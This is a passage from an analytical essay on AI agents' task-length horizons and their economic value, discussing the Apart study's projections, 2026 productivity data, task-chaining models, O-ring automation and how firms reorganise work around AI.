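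#### Why full delegation peaks at twelve minutes

Full delegation is most likely for tasks that take a person about 11.8 minutes. By the index's fitted curve, the odds are about a third as high for a one-minute task and about a twelfth as high for an eight-hour one.

Very short tasks are often part of a physical or personal activity, such as greeting a patient or checking a tool, so an agent can't take them over separately. Long tasks usually include several steps, and a single step that needs a person rules out full delegation.

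Even perfectly coherent agents would complete a smaller share of long tasks than of short ones, because longer tasks are more likely to include a step that only a person is allowed to do. Suppose that each half-hour of work has an independent 10% chance of including such a step. An agent could then complete 90% of half-hour tasks alone, but only 19% of eight-hour ones. Some of the long work that a short-task system can't do would therefore stay with people even if the system could stay coherent for longer.

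The models estimated both the minutes and the levels in the same answers. The peak at 12 minutes therefore reflects the models' own estimates, and nobody has checked it against measured times. If a model tends to rate long tasks as needing a person, the curve will fall with length whether or not agents fail at them.

### From task lengths to dates and dollars

The Apart study combined its estimates of task length with METR's trend to project when coherence would stop limiting AI. It projected that less than 20% of remote tasks would still be out of reach by 2028, and almost none by 2030, assuming that coherence is the only obstacle. Mertens and colleagues also project high success rates by 2030, but they extrapolate from the success rates of written answers rather than from task length.

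The dates depend on METR's early-2025 trend continuing. If agents' horizon was one hour in March 2025 and doubles every seven months, it would reach eight hours in December 2026, about 29 hours at the start of 2028 and about 310 hours at the start of 2030.

The estimates also depend on which durations the study used. If 80% of tasks take eight hours or less, the trend would bring them within reach by the end of 2026, not in 2028. The 80% figure fits the lower ends of the study's duration ranges, but the 2028 date fits the upper ends, three quarters of which were 48 hours (six eight-hour days) or less. The trend reaches 48 hours in mid-2028.

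This may also explain why the study gives two different figures for 2026, which it doesn't reconcile. In one place, the share of tasks within reach rises from nearly 20% in 2026 to almost 100% in 2030, which would be a sudden change over four years. Elsewhere, the share is already above 60% in 2026, so most of the change would have happened by now.

Another premise is that an agent can do every task shorter than its 50% horizon and none that is longer. Relaxing this premise changes the estimate only modestly. If task lengths follow a lognormal distribution with a $\sigma$ of 1.5 and 80% of tasks take under eight hours, an agent with an eight-hour horizon and METR's typical slope would succeed at about 70% of tasks, rather than 80%, because its failures on short tasks outweigh its successes on long ones. Applying a horizon from software tasks to all remote work is a much bigger assumption,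 because horizons differ widely between fields.

#### How 80% of tasks became $3.72 trillion

The study then estimated the economic value of solving coherence. For the five groups of occupations with the most remote work, it treated 80% of tasks as automatable and valued them at $3.72 trillion. That is 80% of an implied total of $4.65 trillion for the five groups, so the estimate assumes that 80% of tasks account for 80% of the value.

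That step is correct only if short tasks account for 80% of pay. Even with the same hourly pay for all tasks, the result depends on how often people do the long ones. The table uses the same lognormal distribution, with 80% of tasks under eight hours in every row:

| How frequency changes with length | Share of hours in tasks of up to 8 hours | Value |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 26% | $1.2 trillion |
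| Half as often when four times as long | 54% | $2.5 trillion |
| Half as often when twice as long | 80% | $3.7 trillion |

The study describes its calculation as a simplification that gives a rough sense of scale. The result is a reasonable rough upper figure, because the last row is a plausible case. But the same task lengths are also consistent with a value one third as large, or even lower if longer tasks pay better per hour.

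### Why hasn't AI automated email?

In May 2025 the best model had a 50% horizon of about an hour. Most emails take less time than that to write, and language models write faster than any person, yet billions of people still wrote their own emails. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, gave three main reasons for this.

Time horizons depend on the field, and METR measured its horizons mostly on software tasks. A similar analysis of chess would have given computers of the early 1990s a horizon of hours or days, though it relies on a speculative link between playing strength and time. Those computers couldn't do a day's work at anything else. By contrast, the best agents of spring 2025 completed just over 40% of a set of simple computer chores that took people a median of 112 seconds.

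The estimates also depend on how reliable the work must be. Ho estimated that the one-hour horizon would shrink to less than a minute at 99% success. Using METR's typical slope, the best models now have a horizon of about eight minutes at that success rate, slightly too short for a ten-minute email. This shortfall matters only for messages that nobody reads before they are sent.

Missing context is the most convincing explanation for why email is hard to automate. Ho went through messages received over the previous year, such as a request for feedback on someone's work and a follow-up to a conversation about a project. To reply, an AI system would have needed to know what people had said in person and what Ho wanted. An employer can easily connect an agent to a calendar, but recording everyone's conversations would raise privacy and security problems, and many people would object.

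Explaining a task to an agent and checking the result also take relatively more time when the task is short. If it takes six minutes to tell an agent what a ten-minute email should say and two minutes to check the draft, the sender saves two minutes. The same eight minutes would hardly matter for a task that takes a day. A system limited to short tasks may therefore be able to do many tasks that nobody has a reason to give it.

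None of Ho's reasons involves an agent losing track of a long task. If those reasons are right, estimates of the reachable share are too high for short tasks wherever the success rates were measured with the context supplied, and longer horizons alone won't correct that.

### 2026 as a test

The Apart study's projection and Ho's explanation lead to different expectations for a year in which horizons grow quickly, as they did in 2026. According to Cotra, the longest horizon METR had measured by mid-January was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, reached about 12 hours. Agents therefore probably passed eight hours about ten months earlier than the 2025 trend implied.

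The exact date is uncertain because METR's possible 30% correction for errors in task lengths would leave Opus 4.6 only just above eight hours. By November the correction no longer mattered much, because it would still leave the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues report at about 19. The old trend wouldn't have reached 27 hours until December 2027.

Productivity statistics show no sign that agents can do most remote tasks, though they could by now if coherence had been the only obstacle. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, close to the average of about 1.9% a year since 1988.

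An effect as large as the study suggests should be visible in productivity growth. If AI had added even a tenth of the $3.72 trillion to output within a year, the gain would have been more than 1% of US GDP, enough to raise productivity growth by about half. A smaller effect could easily be hidden, because productivity growth varies from year to year for other reasons. The result has three plausible interpretations.

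#### The weights were wrong

Counting tasks instead of hours could have greatly overstated the share of work within reach. If 34% of all work is remote, and short tasks make up 26% to 80% of remote work, then short remote tasks make up 9% to 27% of all work.

The range is wide, but even its lower end is too large to be consistent with ordinary growth. If agents took over 9% of all work and people used the time they saved to produce more, output would rise by about 10%, or roughly five years of normal productivity growth. Better weights would change how large an effect to expect eventually, but wouldn't explain why so little has appeared so far.

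#### Adoption lags behind ability

AI use at work is common but limited. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) draws on surveys of nearly 14,000 workers between August 2025 and May 2026. The share of workers who use generative AI for their jobs rose from 33% in August 2024 to 45% in May 2026. But fewer than 3% of work tasks have an AI adoption rate of at least 50% among the people who perform them, and those who use AI may do so for only part of the task.

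AI use also differs from what exposure ratings predict. Only 17% of medical secretaries use AI, compared with a predicted 61%, a gap the researchers link to sensitive records. Almost half of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use it, about twice the predicted share. People who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, so use should spread as more workers gain experience, even if models stop improving.

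The Agent Delegability Index offers some evidence against a simple lag. Across 101 countries, use of Claude correlates at 0.86 with the share of work that the index rates as delegable. But usage in every country could still be far below what is possible, and having a conversation with Claude is not the same as delegating a task.

#### Length was not the binding limit

The best way to separate slow adoption from limits in the agents themselves is to look at people who already use them heavily, such as OpenAI's researchers. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some of them spend up to $23,000 a day on computing for coding agents. Yet agents working alone still failed at more than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks. Hong's test at Epoch AI also suggests limits in the agents, since slow adoption can't explain why models fall short on real tasks when tested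 directly.

So agents fail at much ordinary work that is far shorter than their benchmark horizons, which favours Ho's explanation over the idea that coherence was the main obstacle. The same agents completed fewer of OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks, so length still matters. Horizons in ordinary work may not have reached eight hours yet, since OpenAI's October results imply a horizon of only about 2.2 hours at 50% success.

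Slow adoption and limits other than task length together explain ordinary growth better than either alone. Most workplaces use AI much less than OpenAI does, so better agents would still have had little effect there. But the results at OpenAI suggest that even with equal use, these workplaces would not have gained most of the value the Apart study projected.

One commenter on Ho's essay expected AI to improve more slowly on tasks that track economic output more closely. Thomas Kwa of METR predicted that such tasks would be harder by a constant factor, with progress at a similar pace. Measuring the rate of progress on these tasks would test both predictions. If Kwa is right and the doubling time is 3.6 months, the 12-fold gap between METR's horizon and the one from OpenAI's data amounts to a delay of about 13 months.

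If Kwa is right, agents at OpenAI should be able to complete half of the company's eight-hour tasks without help by around May 2027. OpenAI's own data show slower progress, with the length of tasks agents can complete doubling about every five months. At that pace, they would reach the same point in July or August. Productivity in the wider economy might still take years to respond, but the company's researchers would by then be handing whole days of work to agents. If they weren't, missing context or the need for a person's approval would be a better explanation than task length.

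## Whether the value of short tasks can be added up

For a firm that wants only the same output as before, a reachable share of 60% can reasonably be read as 60% of the value of work, because AI that does 60% of the hours frees 60% of the hours. If the firm wants to produce more, the value of the freed hours depends on what people can do with them, and with a short-task system, the work left for people is mostly long tasks.

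### The most that short tasks can add

Suppose AI does a share $s$ of a job's hours at no cost, and every unit of output needs short and long work in the same proportions as before. People then spend only $1-s$ of the old hours on each unit, so output per worker can rise by a factor of at most

$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

Output could grow by a factor of at most 2 if agents did 50% of the work, 2.5 at 60% and 5 at 80%. The Agent Delegability Index classes 2.5% of work as fully delegable, which would add less than 3% to output. The 35.2% that is at least partly delegable would add at most 54%, even if agents did all of it.

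In the toy economy, AI that did all the half-hour tasks would let the same people produce twice as much. If it then took over the day-long tasks too, they could produce five times the original amount. The day-long tasks take 30 hours, compared with 50 for the half-hour ones, but automating them adds three times as much output. The gain is larger because they are automated second, not because they are longer. Automating them first would have raised output by only 43%. The work people still have to do limits output, and AI that can do only short tasks leaves them the long ones.

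The limit gets much lower if people have to brief and check the AI. If this takes a fraction $c$ of the time the work used to take, the factor becomes

$$\frac{1}{1-s+cs}$$

With $c$ at 0.2, AI that does 80% of the hours multiplies output by 2.8, compared with 5 when $c$ is zero. Setting $c$ to zero is unrealistic for now, because OpenAI's staff stepped in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that their agents completed successfully.

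People who did the short tasks must also be able to do the long ones. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes by default that workers can move freely to tasks AI can't yet do. If they move slowly, those tasks limit output more. Suppose half of a firm's staff do short tasks and half do long ones. If AI takes over the short tasks and all the displaced staff can switch to long ones, output doubles. If only half of them can switch, output rises by 50%. If none can, output stays the same and the firm saves half its wages.

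Assuming fixed proportions may be too strict. A company might need less careful planning if it can get any amount of routine analysis for free. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one kind of work can replace another, and is 0 when the proportions are fixed. For values below 1, a standard production function implies that unlimited free AI labour could multiply output by at most $(1-s)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$. At $\sigma = 0.5$, automating half of the tasks could multiply output by four, instead of by two with fixed proportions. Nobody knows the right value of $\sigma$ for short and long tasks.

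AI labour is also limited. In an illustration from *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), full automation doubles output when machines and workers have equal capacity, but raises it elevenfold when machines have ten times as much. Early automation benefits workers almost exclusively because their labour is scarce. Later, total wages peak and fall while output keeps growing. People doing the remaining long tasks could therefore earn most of the pay for a while, then lose it as AI takes over more tasks.

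### Chains of steps with a single check

Whether it makes sense to give a task to AI can depend on the tasks next to it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps that must all be completed. A person can do a step by hand, or spend time $t$ prompting an AI system and checking its work. Each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, and the person repeats the process until one does, so the step takes $t/q$ of human time on average.

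The AI can also do several adjacent steps in a row while the person checks only the final result. A chain of $n$ steps takes

$$\frac{t_n}{q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n}$$

where $t_n$ is the time needed to prompt the AI and check the last step. Longer chains need fewer checks but are more likely to fail.

One kind of step in the paper takes 8 minutes by hand and 6 minutes to prompt and check, if we count time in minutes, and the AI succeeds 70% of the time. Using AI for one such step takes 8.6 minutes on average, which is slower than doing it by hand. Two steps in a chain succeed only 49% of the time, but they take 12.2 minutes instead of 16. This table extends the example to a job of twelve identical steps, and to more reliable AI:

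| Steps between checks | Human minutes at 70% success per step | At 90% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| 1 | 103 | 80 | 73 |
| 2 | 73 | 44 | 37 |
| 3 | 70 | 33 | 25 |
| 4 | 75 | 27 | 19 |
| 6 | 102 | 23 | 13 |
| 12 | 433 | 21 | 7 |

At 70% success, a system limited to single steps takes longer than using no AI, while one that can do three steps in a row saves 27% of the time. At 90%, the single-step system saves 17% and the system that runs the whole chain saves 78%. The reachable-share sum would count each step as a separate eight-minute task and give 70% and 90%, which overstates the time a single-step system saves by more than 70 percentage points in both cases.

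A less strict limit adds much less human time. A one-hour limit would allow chains of six steps, which take 48 minutes by hand. Compared with running all twelve, this would add only about a minute of human time at 90% success. At 99%, it would nearly double the human time, from 7 minutes to 13. So in this example, the same limit on task length adds more human time as AI gets more reliable.

These savings depend heavily on the assumption that checking a long chain takes no longer than checking its last step. If each additional step added two minutes of checking, the shortest time at 90% success would rise from 21 minutes to 55, and the twelve-step chain would take 99 minutes, slightly longer than doing everything by hand. Demirer and colleagues correctly point out that chaining still saves time if the extra checking takes less time than doing the added step separately, but this doesn't establish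 how much time it saves. They also assume that every new attempt has the same chance of success, whereas the agents in METR's repeated runs failed some tasks on every attempt.

#### Why AI may do steps it is bad at

Chaining can even make it worthwhile to give AI a step that a person does better. The paper's example has three steps:

| Step | By hand | Prompting and checking | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
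| First | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% |

Doing everything by hand takes 39 minutes. If someone decides on each step separately, only the third is worth giving to AI, which reduces the total to 35.4 minutes. If the AI instead repeats the whole chain until an attempt succeeds, the expected total is 15.6 minutes, because each attempt takes 4 minutes to check and about a quarter succeed. The AI does the second step even though it usually fails at it, because having a person do that step would also mean checking or doing the first.

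The saving is this large only if a four-minute check at the end can catch any error made along the way. That could work for software with good tests, but it would be much riskier for a report based on the wrong data, because the report might look fine.

The order of the steps also matters. Demirer and colleagues arrange four steps in two ways, using two of the steps that AI does with 70% success and two that it does badly. When good and bad steps alternate, AI isn't worth using and the work takes 28 minutes. When the two good steps are next to each other, AI does both in a chain and the total falls to 24.2 minutes. The number of tasks AI can do is the same in both cases.

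#### Why the gains come in jumps

As AI improves, a firm may see little benefit until it becomes worthwhile to have the AI do a longer chain of steps. The paper gives an example of a two-step job that takes 14 minutes by hand, with AI quality measured from 0 to 1. Below a quality of 0.5, the firm uses no AI, so improvements save no time. From 0.5 to about 0.92, the AI does only the easier step, and the time falls by less than 4 minutes over that range. Above 0.92, the AI does both steps in a chain, and improving from there to 1 saves more than 6 minutes.

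Each further improvement saves much more time once the 0.92 point is reached, though the time doesn't drop suddenly there. Firms with different workflows would reach this point at different times, so statistics for the whole economy could look smooth. The ordinary productivity growth of 2026 is therefore compatible with large gains later, but it isn't evidence for them.

Demirer and colleagues looked for signs of chaining in records of how people use Claude. They took the order of steps from documents describing business processes and, for O\*NET occupations, from a language model. AI did adjacent steps more often than would happen by chance. It also did a smaller share of the work where the steps it could help with were scattered. In an earlier version of the paper, the average run of consecutive tasks done by AI was only 1.45 tasks long. Among similar tasks in different occupations, AI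 was 4 to 5 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the one before or after it.

This supports the model only modestly, because adjacent tasks may resemble each other in ways the comparison misses, and people may use AI for both without running them as a chain. Long chains were also rare in the data, so most of the savings in the tables above remain theoretical.

### When each task multiplies the others

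In a chain, a failed step has to be repeated, but in other work it can reduce the value of everything else, as when a good legal argument rests on a misread contract. The economist Michael Kremer described such production in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the idea to AI.

Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out their model step by step. A worker divides $h$ hours equally among $n$ tasks. The quality of each task is the time spent on it multiplied by the worker's productivity $a$, and output is the product of all the qualities:

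$$Y_{\text{before}} = \left(\frac{ah}{n}\right)^{n}$$

The firm then automates $k$ of the tasks at a fixed quality $\theta$, and the worker spends all $h$ hours on the rest:

$$Y_{\text{after}} = \theta^{k}\left(\frac{ah}{n-k}\right)^{n-k}$$

If AI automates six tasks out of ten, the worker has 2.5 times as long for each of the other four. With this focus effect, output rises if the AI's quality on the six tasks is above 54% of what the worker used to achieve. A short-task system can therefore be useful even if it is clearly worse than a person.

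The model greatly exaggerates the effect. If the AI matches the worker's old quality, output rises by a factor of $2.5^4$, or 39, compared with 2.5 under the simple limit. The factor is so large because, in the model, doubling the time spent on all ten tasks would multiply output by 1,024, which happens in no ordinary job. If doubling the time only doubled output, the focus effect would raise output by 44%.

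Errors also do more damage when the values of tasks multiply rather than add. Suppose a result is worthless unless all ten of its tasks are done correctly. An unchecked AI system does six of them, getting each right 90% of the time, and a worker does the other four without mistakes. The whole result is then right only 53% of the time, although the average success rate across the ten tasks is 94%. For such work, adding up tasks overstates the value of a short-task system by about 41 percentage points unless someone catches the errors.

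#### The work that stays human

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers can earn more under partial automation, because their remaining tasks become more valuable. They also expect firms to automate tasks in groups, since automating one changes the benefit of automating the next. If they are right, adding up exposure ratings would overstate how many workers AI displaces.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a similar argument in May 2026, saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10%. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, accepts that this could happen but points out that lawyers might instead have less work, and firms might need fewer of them. Each lawyer could handle ten times as many cases by the simple limit. If clients wanted only twice as many, a fifth of the lawyers would be enough.

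Demand therefore affects what the extra output is worth. The reachable share still shows how many hours AI could free, but ten times as much legal work would not be worth ten times as much if clients hardly wanted most of it.

Imas adds that firms have the strongest reason to automate the last task in a job. If automating a task costs $10 million, a firm gains far more when this eliminates the position than when the worker is still needed for 19 other tasks. One reader concluded that such workers would become more and more valuable until a firm suddenly replaced them. If long-horizon coherence is the last ability AI lacks for a job, gaining it could be worth far more than the share of hours spent on long tasks suggests.

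Imas considers truck drivers more at risk than management consultants, because driving is most of a trucker's job while a consultant has many different tasks. Few jobs seem to be as concentrated in one task as the trucker's. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, grouped O\*NET's tasks into 38 categories and had a language model estimate how much time each occupation spends on them. A single category took up more than half the time in only 2% of occupations. The focus effect is therefore possible in most jobs, but having many tasks doesn't show that the quality of one multiplies the value of the others.

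### Whether the expert work goes or stays

Automating the easy part of a job has a different effect from automating the hard part, even if both take the same number of hours. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, illustrate this with two occupations that lost many routine tasks to computers. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept problem-solving tasks. Inventory clerks lost some of their more expert tasks, such as computing prices, and kept counting, stocking and weighing.

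| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson explain the difference by who can do the remaining work. Pay rises when only the expert tasks are left, because fewer people qualify, and falls when the expert tasks disappear, because more people can do the job. The explanation assumes that the same workers have to do all the tasks left in an occupation, as when a professor who travels also has to file the expense claims.

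Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations by comparing official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018. They measured expertise from the words in each description rather than by judging what the task involves, because rare words that belong to one field tend to indicate specialised work. This is better evidence than two occupations chosen as examples. However, they acknowledge another plausible explanation for the fall in the number of accounting clerks, which is that computers may have made clerks so productive that employers needed fewer.

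The result matters for the reachable share because pay weights come from jobs as they are now. Take a job with 60 hours of short work and 40 hours of long work at the same pay. If automating the short work raised pay for the long work by 39%, as happened to accounting clerks' pay, the short work's share of the total would fall from 60% to 52%. If pay for the long work fell by 13%, as inventory clerks' pay did, the share would rise to 63%. These are only illustrations, because much else affected wages over those four decades.

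Some short tasks require more expertise than long ones. A radiologist may need years of training to read a scan in a few minutes. A long project can consist mainly of record-keeping that requires patience. If AI takes over short expert tasks, more people could do the long work that remains, so that work would limit output less.

In Freund and Mann's simulations, averages for an occupation can hide opposite effects on its workers. When AI takes over information processing in office jobs, the workers who are best at it leave and lose pay, while those who are better at dealing with customers or coordinating others stay and earn more. Similarly, if AI took over only short tasks, people who are already good at the remaining long work would benefit most from it.

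### Redrawing the jobs

The calculations so far treat the division of work as fixed, but firms can rearrange it to suit a new tool. According to Freund and Mann, weavers kept working in large numbers after power looms arrived, but their work shifted to repairing faults and keeping several looms running. Computer-controlled tools similarly moved machinists from positioning tools to monitoring and correcting programs. Demirer and colleagues note that steam engines, electricity and computers brought modest gains until firms reorganised production around them.

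If short-task systems follow this pattern, they can do more work than the way jobs are organized today would suggest. A firm could write down what people now remember, divide projects at better points and let customers or colleagues use the AI directly.

The hypothetical accountant shows how much this could matter. As the jobs stand, only the half-hour questions from colleagues are short, and they fill 40% of the year. Splitting off the bank reconciliations and tax schedules raises the share to 73%. The table assumes that the AI does every piece correctly and that the accountant spends 15 minutes briefing and checking it each time:

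| Arrangement | Share of hours AI takes over | Accountant's remaining hours | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers the questions, through the accountant | 40% | 1,440 | 1.25 times |
| AI also does reconciliations and tax schedules | 73% | 908 | 2 times |
| Colleagues ask the AI directly | 73% | 548 | 3.3 times |

The last change doesn't affect which tasks the AI can do, but it removes 1,440 hand-overs. It also shifts some of the checking to colleagues, who may be worse at spotting a wrong answer. Even so, reorganising the work moves the reachable share by 33 points here, much more than the change in pay weights did.

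#### Why firms may combine jobs instead

Splitting work into small pieces adds hand-over time that AI doesn't remove. In the long-run version of the model by Demirer and colleagues, a broad job costs more per hour because it requires more skills, but every boundary between jobs adds time for a hand-over. This is why professors wipe their own boards, although someone paid less could do it. Handing over a finished design is fairly easy, but someone who takes over halfway through has to reconstruct what the previous person knew.

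AI can make it worthwhile to combine jobs. In one example, the first step takes a long time but little skill, and the second is quick but needs a lot of skill. Without AI, two specialists cost 26 units and one person doing both steps costs 36. If AI halves the time needed for the first step and the skill needed for the second, two specialists cost 18 and one person costs 16, because the hand-over is now a larger share of the two specialists' total. So better AI could lead to work being divided less between people, even if each person uses it for short steps.

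Gans gives the example of a radiologist whose hospital starts using AI to read images. The hospital could have one person both talk to other doctors and supervise the AI, or it could give the two tasks to different specialists. Estimates that assume the old job description can therefore be too optimistic or too pessimistic about what happens to workers.

#### What reorganised firms look like

The best evidence that firms benefit from reorganising around AI comes from an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups. In *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning gave some of the firms information about how others had reorganised production around AI. Compared with the rest, these firms found 44% more uses for AI, completed 12% more tasks and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Although they grew faster, they didn't want to hire more people.

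Because this was an experiment, the difference is unlikely to come from better firms choosing to use more AI. It supports the view that the gains depend on how firms arrange their work as well as on how capable the models are. But the largest revenue gains were among the top tenth of firms, so 1.9 times is a poor guide to what a typical firm would gain. Startups also have few old routines to change, so a hospital or a bank would probably find it harder to rearrange its work.

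Kim and Koning's *AI-Native Firms* (2026) also compares startups built around AI with others of the same age and industry. According to the abstract posted on Marginal Revolution (2026), the AI-native firms are 25% smaller, and their shares of managers and entry-level workers are each about 15% lower. Their valuations are comparable, which implies about a third more value per employee. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, since investors may expect more from AI companies, and the founders chose which kind of firm to build.

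Neither study measured the length of the tasks that AI did, so the higher revenue and smaller teams could come from short tasks, long chains or AI built into the product. Kim and Koning consider AI in the product a primary reason these startups need fewer knowledge workers. The smaller share of managers is some reason to doubt that these firms mainly divide work into many small pieces for people to coordinate. Researchers could test how much reorganisation helps short-task systems by repeating the experiment with a limit on how long an agent may work before a person has to check it.
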